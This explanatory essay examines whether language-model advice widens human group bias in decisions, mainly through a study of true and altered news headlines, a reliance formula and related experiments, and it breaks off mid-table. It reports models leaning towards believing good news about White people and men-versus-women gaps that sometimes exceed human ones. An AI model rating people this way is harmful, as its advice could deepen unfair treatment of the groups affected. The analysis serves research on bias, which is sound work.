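# Do language models reinforce human bias when they help people decide?

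## The claim and the quantities needed to test it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers build one in two stages. The program first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Further training then steers it towards words that make a good reply to a request, producing a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. People wrote much of the text used in the first stage, so the program can pick up any patterns that text contains about men and women, or about Black and white Americans.

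Many users want help with a decision. Chatterji and colleagues sorted a large sample of ChatGPT messages from 2024 and 2025 by purpose and classed about 49% as "asking", where the user wanted information or clarification to inform a decision. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users and finds that asking is still the largest category outside work. Anthropic looked at roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026; in about 38,000 of them, or 6%, someone asked what they should do in their own life. Some requests for advice, such as a question about a training plan, involve no judgement of another person. The counts therefore show how common advice has become but give little indication of how often it affects the way one person treats another.

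The claim is that language models reinforce human bias when they advise people on decisions. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) compared models with people at telling genuine news headlines from altered ones. The models were more accurate, but they shared some of the human tendency to believe good news about one social group more readily than about another. Abels and Lenaerts inferred that models "are likely to reinforce existing biases when assisting in decision-making". In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make the stronger claim that models amplify human bias, that people who work with them adopt it, and that the resulting decisions enter the text that trains the next model.

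Both statements are about assisted decisions, which a person makes after seeing a model's advice. Testing a model alone for accuracy or bias does not measure such decisions.

### Accuracy and the gap can rise together

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for something, and 50 in each group are qualified. The people deciding reject 35 of the 50 unqualified applicants in each group when they work alone and 42 when they have a model's advice. The table gives the rest of this invented example.

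| | Qualified approved, group A | Qualified approved, group B | Gap | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 of 50 (70%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 points | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |
| People with advice | 48 of 50 (96%) | 38 of 50 (76%) | 20 points | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The decisions are much better, but the gap is twice as wide. Both groups benefit, with eight more qualified members getting through in group B and thirteen more in group A. Someone could reasonably prefer the second row to the first, but they couldn't learn about the gap from a report that gave only the rise in accuracy.

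In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed physicians photographs of skin disease and then a suggested diagnosis from an image classifier (not a language model). On the eight main diseases, primary-care physicians' leading diagnosis was right 13% of the time before the suggestion and 22% after it. They were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and this gap grew by five percentage points after the suggestion, even though the classifier was about equally accurate on both. Dermatologists improved from 27% to 36%, with no statistically significant widening of the gap.

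### A gap compared with what?

A group gap is a difference in how comparable cases from two social groups are judged or treated. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which cases are comparable. The table compares qualified applicants from one group with qualified applicants from the other. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) mainly uses the same standard, known as equality of opportunity, which requires that people who deserve a favourable decision be equally likely to get one, whatever their group.

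Comparing all applicants can give a different result from comparing only the qualified ones. In a modified version of the example, 60 of the 100 people in group A are qualified, and 40 of the 100 in group B. People deciding alone approve 50 from each group, but with advice they approve exactly the qualified applicants. Approval rates across all applicants now differ by 20 points, but there is no gap among the qualified, since all of them are approved. A gap is therefore not necessarily unjustified. Calling it unjustified requires a view about which differences between people may count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes widely differing views on this. Nearly everyone in that debate who compares groups accepts that like cases deserve like treatment, but they disagree about what makes cases alike.

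One popular measure of equality between groups requires that a given risk score correspond to the same likelihood of the outcome in both groups. Another requires equal error rates. When the outcome is more common in one group, no imperfect tool can satisfy both measures, except in highly unusual circumstances.

The record of who is qualified can also be wrong. If a firm uses old performance ratings to decide who counts as qualified, and managers rated group B unfairly low, some qualified members of group B are left out of the comparison. An unjustified gap between the groups can then be missing from the figures.

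### Three gaps and a rule that connects them

Once the comparison is fixed, the claim involves three quantities. The unassisted gap is the group gap when people decide alone. The model gap is the group gap in the model's own answers. The assisted gap is the group gap when people decide with the model's advice.

Reinforcement means that advice widens a gap in the direction people already lean. Advice introduces bias if it creates a gap where people deciding alone had none, and preserves bias if it leaves an existing gap the same size. Researchers often call all three "amplification", which hides the differences between them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) instead uses "compound human-AI bias", because human and machine biases may interact in ways other than amplifying each other.

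The last quantity is reliance, written w: the weight a person gives to the model's advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (copied). Suppose a person's final judgement is a weighted average of what they would have decided alone and what the model recommends. Then, for the qualified members of each group,

assisted approval rate = (1 − w) × rate when people decide alone + w × model's rate.

Write this once for group A and once for group B. If w is the same in both, subtracting one line from the other gives

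assisted gap = (1 − w) × unassisted gap + w × model gap.

Ge and colleagues use the same weighted average in their formal treatment and point out that it also covers yes-or-no decisions, which have no intermediate answers. For these decisions, w is the probability that the person adopts the model's answer, and the arithmetic stays the same.

Moving the unassisted gap to the left-hand side makes the consequence easier to see:

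assisted gap − unassisted gap = w × (model gap − unassisted gap).

When both gaps point the same way, then, advice widens the gap only if the model gap is larger than the human one. A few invented cases, with reliance at 0.5:

| Unassisted gap | Model gap | Assisted gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | reinforcement |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | preserved bias |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | narrower gap |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | introduced bias |

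In the third row, which people tend to miss, the model is biased in the same direction as its users, and any competent test would detect this. Its advice still makes their decisions more even because it is less biased than they are. A model biased in the opposite direction can cancel the human gap or, if users rely on it enough, reverse it.

This is why it matters whether a model matches human bias or exaggerates it. Under this rule, a model that exactly matches human bias preserves the gap without reinforcing it. Preserving a bias may be bad enough, and agreement from a machine may make people more confident in their judgments. Both points seem fair, but they are different claims and need different evidence.

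In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) had participants predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. People tended to average their own number with the algorithm's at a constant weight, even when they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This supports the form of the rule, although the task did not involve social groups. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates the weight, w, in a forecasting task at 0.65 for one kind of AI adviser, 0.55 for another and 0.55 for a human expert.

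The value of w depends on how it is measured. In the same paper, the 0.55 for the second AI adviser falls to 0.41 when measured by how far people moved from their first forecast towards the recommendation. With an unassisted gap of 10 points and a model gap of 30, the assisted gap would be 21 points using the first value and about 18 using the second. If reliance is equal and people give the advice any weight, whether the gap widens depends on the unassisted and model gaps, and w affects how much it widens.

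### When people follow advice more readily for one group

The rule fails if reliance differs between the groups, and a model with no gap of its own can then widen the human one. In the earlier example, people deciding alone approve 70% of the qualified in group A and 60% in group B. A model recommends approving 80% of the qualified in both groups, so the model gap is zero. With reliance at 0.5 for both groups, the approval rates become 75% and 70%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. If reliance is instead 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B, the rates become 78% and 64%, and the gap grows to 14 points.

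Ge and colleagues work out which advice is safe against this. The model's own gap must be no larger than the human one. For every type of applicant, the model must also recommend members of the favoured group no more often than people alone would accept them, and members of the other group no less often. A model that recommended 65% of both groups would pass in the example, because group A could only move down from 70% and group B only up from 60%. But such advice can never help a qualified member of group A. And where people alone have no gap, the only safe advice is identical to what they would have decided anyway.

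They also ran a simulation on criminal sentencing records from Virginia, assuming that judges would respond to new advice as they had to an existing risk tool. The most accurate advice widened the racial gap for 54% of the 170 judges. Advice designed to be fair on its own improved fairness on average but still widened the gap for 14% of judges.

The primary-care physicians in the skin-disease experiment look like another instance. The classifier was almost as accurate on dark skin as on light skin, so relying on it equally for both should have narrowed the physicians' own accuracy gap. Groh and colleagues tentatively propose that a classifier's suggestion prompts generalists to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about what to rule out on dark skin.

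### What has to be true for the claim to hold

With roughly equal reliance, the claim needs four links:

- People deciding alone have a gap.
- The model has a larger gap in the same direction.
- People follow the advice.
- The effect holds in real decisions.

Whether a model's gap is larger than people's needs checking one attribute at a time. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared older GPT models with people at choosing between hypothetical immigrants. Being a doctor rather than a janitor raised the chance of selection by 34.9% among humans, 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and 86.8% for GPT-4. The models also slightly preferred women, much as people did. The same models could therefore reinforce people's preference for doctors while only preserving their preference for women. Whether favouring doctors is unjustified depends on what one thinks immigration policy is for. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say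 that studies typically find exaggerated effects in models, which is relevant evidence for a larger gap but allows for exceptions.

There is stronger evidence that people follow advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contrary information. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that counting agreement with the AI mixes real reliance with cases where the person already thought the same. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording each person's answer before showing the advice, then measuring how often or how far the answer changes.

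*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people follow good advice and discard the biased part. Its participants saw advice from a model that was right 75% of the time, in four versions ranging from a bare recommendation to one with a detailed breakdown and written explanations. Appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the advice more often. They got no better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment did not measure group gaps, but if the same holds for biased advice, a richer explanation would raise w, and more of the model gap would reach people's decisions along with the rest of the advice.

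The link to real decisions is the hardest to test. An audit examines a model alone, usually by changing only the group named in otherwise identical cases, so it can measure only the model gap. A proxy task, a simple task that researchers study in place of the real decision, can measure all three gaps, but only for that task. People may rely on a model differently when they make the real decision, because automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A volunteer rating examples on a screen isn't accountable for the result in the way that a manager who has to work with the person hired is.

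## A headline experiment in which models beat people and shared their bias

In *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a group's combined judgement could avoid its members' biases. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research, and asked them to tell genuine news headlines from altered ones. Abels and Lenaerts later gave the same headlines to language models and compared their answers with the participants'.

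### How people judged the headlines

Every headline compared two social groups and carried clearly good or bad news for one of them. The researchers altered a headline by swapping the groups. One genuine headline begins "Men more likely than women to say they are financially better off"; in the altered version, women are more likely than men to say so. The 120 genuine headlines and their 120 altered versions were split equally among gender, age and ethnicity (mostly White and African Americans).

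The researchers divided the 240 headlines into five sets of 48, half of them altered, and kept the two versions of a headline in different sets. Forty people rated each set, which gave 9,600 ratings. For each headline they answered the question "How likely is it that this headline is real?" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted into numbers:

| Answer | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Undecided | Likely | Very likely |
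|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Participants were paid a flat fee whatever their score, and the median participant finished in just under nine minutes, or about 11 seconds a headline. Participants did little better than chance. An answer of "likely" scored 0.75 on a genuine headline and 0.25 on an altered one, so someone who answered "undecided" throughout would score 0.5. Men averaged 0.524 and women 0.554, a difference that appeared mainly on headlines about gender.

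Ratings of the two versions of a headline should mirror each other. If people rate the men's version 0.8, they should rate the women's version about 0.2. When the ratings don't mirror each other, psychologists call it a framing effect, and Abels and colleagues detected one in 44% of headlines. On average, participants leaned towards the correct answer on both versions of 52 headlines and towards the wrong answer on both versions of 19. They believed both versions of 34 and doubted both versions of the remaining 15. They believed both versions of most age headlines, but of no ethnicity headline. The pattern persisted when the researchers rewrote headlines from one category to fit another, so it seems to depend on the groups named rather than the particular stories.

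On ethnicity, participants working without assistance made more mistakes with altered headlines that were good news for White people and with genuine headlines that were bad news for them. Both mistakes come from believing more readily that White people are doing better.

An earlier demonstration by the same group, *Bias Mitigation in Decision-Making with Expert Advice* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), described a website that also asked people whether a candidate should get a loan and whether someone was likely to reoffend. The 2024 study covers only headlines, so the comparison with models does too.

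### The same headlines, given to 18 models

Abels and Lenaerts tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The oldest was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the newest dated from December 2024. They offered the models the same five answers and set the temperature to 0, which makes a model return its most likely next word instead of sampling among several.

Each prompt also contained four example headlines with the expected answers. The examples came from the same category as the headline being judged, were balanced between genuine and altered headlines and between good and bad news, and never included the other version of that headline. Abels and Lenaerts included them partly because earlier work had found that examples improve accuracy. Abels and colleagues do not mention giving their participants such examples, and they did not tell them what share of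 the headlines was genuine. The models therefore had hints about the task that people seem to have lacked.

The wording also differed slightly. People judged whether a headline was "real", while the main prompt asked models whether it was "true". Abels and Lenaerts tried several wordings and found that models were most accurate with "true", slightly less accurate with "real", and considerably less accurate with "fake", "false" or "altered".

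All 18 models beat the average person, who identified 55.0% of headlines correctly. GPT-4o reached 72.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70.4%, but the average model reached about 61%, and the weakest, Mistral's Nemo, 55.4%. These scores are the share of headlines identified correctly, unlike the distance-based scores in the human study, and Abels and Lenaerts do not say how they counted "undecided". The examples alone could explain Nemo's small lead. They are a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o's 17-point lead, but only a run without them would show how much they contributed.

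### Counterfactual bias and its sign

Abels and Lenaerts measured the group gap with a quantity they call counterfactual bias. For a group g and its counterpart g′,

counterfactual bias = average belief in headlines with good news for g − average belief in headlines with good news for g′.

The researchers calculated the bias separately for genuine and altered headlines. A positive number means more belief in good news about White people than about African Americans, about men than about women, or about older people than about younger ones, and a negative number means the reverse. If people rated genuine headlines with good news for White people at 0.60 on average, and those with good news for African Americans at 0.43, the bias would be +0.17. Someone who judged every headline correctly and with full confidence would score zero, because they would give every genuine headline a 1 and every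 altered one a 0.

The name is a little misleading because swapping the groups turns a genuine headline into an altered one, so a comparison within the genuine headlines compares different stories rather than two versions of the same story. Each figure is also based on only 40 headlines, about 20 on each side, so differences of a few hundredths between models could easily be noise.

The framing measure compares the two versions of a story, and the models did better on it than people. They showed very little framing effect on age headlines and none on ethnicity headlines, but they resembled people on gender headlines. Six of the 18 models showed no framing effect in any category.

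A judge could be consistent in this way and still be biased. A judge who always rates the version that favours White people 0.8 and the version that favours African Americans 0.2 would show no framing effect, because the two ratings always add up to 1. Yet the counterfactual bias would be +0.6 on both genuine and altered headlines, and the judge would lean towards the correct answer only half the time.

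### Where the models leaned

This table compares the average person with the averaged ratings of groups of eight models.

| Headlines | Average person | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, altered | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Ethnicity, genuine | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Gender, altered | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Gender, genuine | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Age, altered | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Age, genuine | −0.01 | +0.03 |

The shared bias was clearest for ethnicity. On genuine headlines, all but one of the 18 models had a statistically significant gap in favour of White people. The gap was larger than the average person's in 14 models on genuine headlines and in 12 on altered ones. Gender gaps were smaller and usually favoured women, as they did among people, and about half the models or slightly fewer had a significant gender gap. Age made little difference for models or people.

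In a later summary of the study, Abels and Lenaerts wrote that models "frequently amplify" the biases in human responses. They had measured a model gap that was often larger than the unassisted gap. This is one of the conditions for reinforcement, and the data on ethnicity support it fairly well.

Part of the difference may come from models giving more extreme ratings. Abels and colleagues found that people preferred "likely" and "unlikely" to the two "very" options. Suppose two judges believe the same headlines, 60% of those that favour White people and 40% of those that favour African Americans. The gap is 0.10 for a judge who uses only "likely" and "unlikely", but 0.20 for one who uses only "very likely" and "very unlikely". A model that used the ends of the scale more often than people would appear more biased for this reason alone. Its advice would still have a larger effect on anyone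 who averaged it with their own rating.

The models also varied a lot, and the more accurate ones were not reliably less biased:

| Model | Accuracy | Ethnicity, altered | Ethnicity, genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | +0.18 | +0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.4% | +0.35 | +0.32 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.0% | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 59.6% | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Mistral Nemo | 55.4% | −0.06 | +0.15 |

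Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the second most accurate model and had the largest gap on altered headlines. Claude 3 Opus appears nearly unbiased on genuine headlines, but its gap on altered ones was twice that of the average person. Nemo's gaps were small, but that is weak evidence that it is unbiased. It got 93% of the altered ethnicity headlines right and only 25% of the genuine ones, which means it rejected most headlines and had little room to favour good news about one group.

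### Why averaging several models keeps the bias

Counterfactual bias is a difference between two averages, so when several models' answers are averaged, the gap in the result equals the average of the models' individual gaps. Averaging can cancel a bias only if some models lean the other way. On genuine ethnicity headlines all 18 models leaned towards White people, and on altered ones 17 did. The averaged answers had a gap of +0.24 on genuine headlines and +0.14 on altered ones, the same as the average of the individual gaps.

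Abels and Lenaerts say that simple averaging "can exacerbate existing biases". Their example is the altered gender headlines, where the averaged crowd had a significant gap but only a minority of the individual models did. The crowd's gap was −0.11, the same as the average of the 18 individual gaps, so averaging preserved the bias in the sense used in the previous section. It also removed some of the noise from the ratings, which made a shared bias easier to detect.

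Correlated errors help to explain a different result, which is that averaging added little accuracy. Groups of eight people scored 61.1% when Abels and Lenaerts averaged their ratings, up from 55.0% for individuals. Groups of eight models rose only from about 61% to 65.2%. To measure how far two judges make the same mistakes, Abels and Lenaerts used the Q-statistic:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) ÷ (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right).

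Each term is a count of headlines. Q is 0 when the judges' errors are unrelated and approaches 1 as they come to fail on the same headlines. Here are two invented pairs, each rating 100 headlines, with counts chosen to come close to the study's averages:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 35 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 0.37 |
| Two models | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.88 |

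When model A is wrong, model B is also wrong in 30 of 40 cases. When the first person is wrong, the second is also wrong in 25 of 45 cases, so a second person supplies the right answer more often than a second model does. In the actual data, Q averaged 0.855 among models and 0.387 among people.

Later work on other tasks also finds that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had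 the right answer on 98.4% of questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little diversity among them. None of these results concerns bias between social groups, but they make it doubtful that checking one model's advice against another's provides an independent opinion.

### Mixing people and models

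Abels and Lenaerts also built mixed crowds from the stored human ratings and the models' answers. With simple averaging, these crowds had ethnicity gaps of +0.13 on altered headlines and +0.21 on genuine ones. The gaps were +0.11 and +0.17 for crowds of people alone, and +0.14 and +0.24 for crowds of models alone. The reliance rule with equal weights predicts +0.125 and +0.205 for the mixed crowds, which nearly matches the actual gaps. But this agreement is not evidence that people behave as the rule assumes, because a computer did the averaging.

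Abels and Lenaerts then gave some members more weight than others. One method, stacking, learns a fixed weight for each member from headlines whose status is known. Another, the ExpertiseTree, starts with one set of weights for all headlines and gives a category, such as ethnicity, its own weights only if that improves the estimated performance. A participant who does well on gender but poorly on ethnicity can then have a high weight for gender headlines and a low one for ethnicity headlines. They always tested the weights on headlines that they had not used to fit them.

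In this table, "top models" are those with the highest scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Every crowd has eight members.

| Crowd and method | Accuracy | Ethnicity, altered | Ethnicity, genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and random models, simple average | 64.1% | +0.13 | +0.21 |
| People and top models, simple average | 67.8% | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| People and top models, fixed weights | 77.2% | +0.11 | +0.13 |
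| Top models only, ExpertiseTree | 75.2% | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| People only, ExpertiseTree | 74.9% | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| People and top models, ExpertiseTree | 81.3% | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Choosing better models while still averaging their answers made the crowd more accurate but also more biased. Learned weights raised accuracy and reduced bias. The mixed crowd of people and models did best with an ExpertiseTree, which left gender and age gaps no larger than 0.03 in either direction. Including people helped reduce the ethnicity gap, which was more than twice as large when the same method was used on a crowd of only top models.

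The result is encouraging, but the method requires knowing the correct answers. The researchers knew which headlines they had altered. An employer who wanted to weight recruiters and models this way would have to rely on records of who was qualified, which can be biased. The weights for the mixed crowds are also based on little data, because each participant rated only 16 headlines in each category.

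### No participant saw a model's advice

Participants in both studies worked without help from the models, and Abels and Lenaerts combined the human and model ratings afterwards. They measured the unassisted gap and the model gap separately, but did not measure reliance or the assisted gap. The claim that models reinforce bias is therefore an inference from those two measurements.

The rule gives some idea of what the advice might do. Suppose the average person gave a model's rating half the weight, whatever group the headline favoured:

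| Adviser | Altered: gap alone → with advice | Genuine: gap alone → with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models | 0.09 → 0.115 | 0.17 → 0.205 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.09 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.245 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.09 → 0.135 | 0.17 → 0.115 |

The average model would reinforce the bias slightly, increasing it by 0.035, or about a seventh of one step on the five-point scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would more than double the gap on altered headlines. Claude 3 Opus would widen it on altered headlines and narrow it on genuine ones, so the direction of the effect can depend on the model and the kind of headline. These estimates assume equal reliance. People who already find good news about White people more believable might follow a model more readily when it agrees with them, which would make the gaps wider than estimated.

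Researchers could test people who see the model's advice. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 278 people rated the accuracy of political headlines without help and 244 rated headlines that carried an AI-generated credibility label. The same design with the swapped-group headlines would directly measure the gap in judgments people make with AI help.

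### Would newer models do the same?

All 18 models are now old, and there seems to be no published rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. VUB, a university in Brussels, lists none among Abels's publications. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instead study how models behave in games about cooperation and shared resources. They cite the headline study for its warning about low diversity, along with newer work in which models gave more varied answers when given value profiles drawn from real populations. Such profiles might help a crowd of models on the headline task, but Abels and Lenaerts did not try them there.

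The old results are a poor guide to what a rerun would find, because the gaps changed even between models from the same developer. The gap on genuine ethnicity headlines rose from +0.06 with Claude 3 Opus to +0.32 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell from +0.31 with GPT-4 to +0.24 with GPT-4o, while the gap on altered headlines tripled.

On this task, a model's gap must eventually shrink as its accuracy improves. Its error on a genuine headline is the distance between its rating and 1. The gap is its average error on headlines that favour African Americans minus its average error on those that favour White people. With equal numbers of each, the gap can't exceed twice the overall average error. A model with an average error of 0.05 on genuine headlines could therefore have a gap of at most 0.10, well below the average person's 0.17. If people relied on its advice equally for both kinds of headline,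 the advice would narrow their own gap, even if all the model's remaining errors favoured White people. GPT-4o was far less accurate than that, misjudging a quarter of the genuine ethnicity headlines.

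## Can judging headlines stand in for real decisions?

Rerunning the headline experiment with the newest models would still only measure how they judge headlines. Abels and Lenaerts drew a wider conclusion about decision-making, and they suggest hiring as one use for their mixed crowds of people and models. They acknowledge that they used a single dataset and that other data might give different results. Judging a headline differs from deciding about a person in several ways, some of which affect the bias figures.

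### When a belief about statistics looks like prejudice

Each headline in the experiment made a claim about two groups, but an employer or a doctor decides about one person. Someone can believe, correctly, that White Americans earn more on average than Black Americans without thinking less of any Black applicant.

Imagine a reader who knows only that 70% of the statistics behind such headlines favour White people. With nothing else to go on, the reader gives every headline that favours White people a belief of 0.7 and every headline that favours African Americans a belief of 0.3. The counterfactual bias is +0.4, which is larger than the ethnicity gap of any of the 18 models. Yet the reader leans towards the correct answer only half the time:

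| Headline | Belief | Leans the right way? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, favours White people | 0.7 | Yes |
| Genuine, favours African Americans | 0.3 | No |
| Altered, favours White people | 0.7 | No |
| Altered, favours African Americans | 0.3 | Yes |

The same belief would be useful outside the experiment. If 70% of real statistics do favour White people, the reader would lean the right way on 70% of headlines. This advantage disappears in the experiment because Abels and colleagues chose equal numbers of genuine headlines favouring each group. This was sensible, because an unbalanced set would reward anyone who simply favoured White people. But it means that counterfactual bias could reflect either prejudice or a reasonable estimate of how often each group comes out ahead.

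A much weaker belief would be enough to produce the gaps in the study. If a reader thinks that a share p of the statistics favour White people, the gap is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The average person's gap of +0.17 on genuine headlines corresponds to a p of 58.5%, and the models' gap of +0.24 to 62%. People and models might differ by only a few percentage points in how often they expect White people to be doing better. Such a belief is probably not the whole explanation, because it would produce the same gap on altered headlines, where both people and models had smaller gaps.

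The best reply is that a belief about groups can do harm without any prejudice behind it. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges a person partly by the average of that person's group. Take an employer who believes that 60% of applicants from group A are qualified and 50% from group B. Every applicant takes a work test, which 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people pass. For someone who passes, the employer's estimate of the chance that they are qualified is

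group A: (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

group B: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If the employer interviews only people who are at least 85% likely to be qualified, everyone in group A who passed gets an interview and nobody in group B does. Among qualified applicants, the interview rate is then 80 percentage points higher in group A. This can happen even when the employer's beliefs are perfectly accurate.

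I find this reply convincing about the kind of harm but not about its size.

Beliefs about a group matter less when there is better evidence about the individual. If 99% of qualified people and 1% of unqualified people passed the test, the two estimates would be 99.3% and 99.0%, and the employer would interview both. A headline shows the reader the groups and the topic but no evidence about individuals, so beliefs about the groups have far more influence than they would in a decision about a detailed application.

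### Quick answers from lay people with nothing at stake

Participants spent about 11 seconds on each headline and faced no penalty for a wrong answer. They may also have grown tired. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to judge news texts and found that accuracy fell after about 30 in a row. The headline experiment had 48. This is weak evidence of fatigue, though, because their participants averaged only about two judgments each, so few can have reached 30.

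Careless answers would make the human gap look smaller than it is, because random clicks average 0.5 whichever group a headline favours. On genuine ethnicity headlines, the gap was 0.24 for models and 0.17 for people. If 30% of the human answers were random, a gap of 0.24 among the attentive answers would show up as 0.17. Nobody has shown that so many answers were random, but inattention on that scale could explain why the models looked more biased than people. In that case, a model's advice would preserve an attentive person's bias rather than reinforce it.

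More careful thought could also reduce the bias. Abels and colleagues cite research in which people became less biased when asked to justify or reconsider their decisions. Higher stakes could therefore move the human gap in either direction. People do make many real judgments quickly and with little personally at stake, especially about news, so the experiment is a much better stand-in for those judgments than for a hiring panel's decisions.

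The participants were also lay people, all from English-speaking countries, and 122 of the 200 were White. Abels and colleagues don't claim that the general population shares these participants' biases, but they expect the participants to resemble the crowds that might check news in practice. Experts would probably be more accurate. Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between accuracy and self-reported expertise, so expertise accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. But experts might not be less biased, since the more accurate models in the headline experiment were not reliably less biased. A lay sample is still a reasonable place to start, because most people who ask a chatbot for advice are not experts.

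### False headlines and missing articles

By design, half the headlines were false, a far higher share than most readers see in a newspaper. Believing most headlines, which is sensible in ordinary life, was therefore a poor strategy in the experiment.

The study's unrealistic mix of genuine and altered headlines matters less than it might seem, because the researchers calculated the gaps for each kind separately, and anyone can recombine them in more realistic proportions. With 95% genuine headlines, the average person's ethnicity gap would be 0.95 × 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.09, or about 0.17, and the models' would be about 0.24. This assumes that people would rate each headline as they did before. If false headlines were rare, people might become less wary and believe nearly every headline, which would limit how large the gap could be.

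The lack of a source or an article is harder to dismiss, since a reader with doubts can normally open the story. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested what an article adds. They wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four Chinese models to rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with a neutral headline, emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, while positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52.

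When the models also received the body of the article, the bias in their severity ratings fell by 54% to 80%, depending on the model, but some remained in all four. The study concerned wording, not social groups, and Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals for these effects. Still, it gives some reason to expect that headline-only tests exaggerate how biased models are when they have more to read.

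If researchers added articles to the swapped-group experiment, they would have to swap the groups in the articles too, because the original text would state which group was doing better and give the answer away. This would test how models weigh evidence alongside their expectations, which is closer to what an employer does with an application.

### When people did see a model's verdict

No participant in the headline experiment received advice. An earlier experiment did show people a model's verdicts, although on political headlines. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them 40 headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged the headlines alone, and others saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each one. The journal PNAS published the study in 2024, but the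 model's verdicts date from early 2023:

| | Model said true | Model was unsure | Model said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Participants who always saw the model's fact-checks scored 4.5 points lower than those who judged alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points.

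The average hides some of the model's influence. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when the model called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it answered "unsure". The model's advice was also of limited use. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts the model's accuracy at 52%. The result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore good advice.

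DeVerna later told PsyPost that this version of ChatGPT was "now outdated". Current chatbots can search the web, but that does not always solve the problem. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on over 6,000 political claims. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, search helped some models much more than others, and the largest gains came from giving them relevant summaries of professional fact-checks.

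He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave people a far better adviser. Their 705 participants rated their trust in political headlines, discussed each headline with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with web search, and rated their trust again. The researchers made one version of the chatbot lean left and another lean right. Both versions were correct about 80% to 91% of the time, partly because the researchers had told the chatbots to consult fact-checking sites. The table gives the average change in trust on a five-point scale. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

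| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
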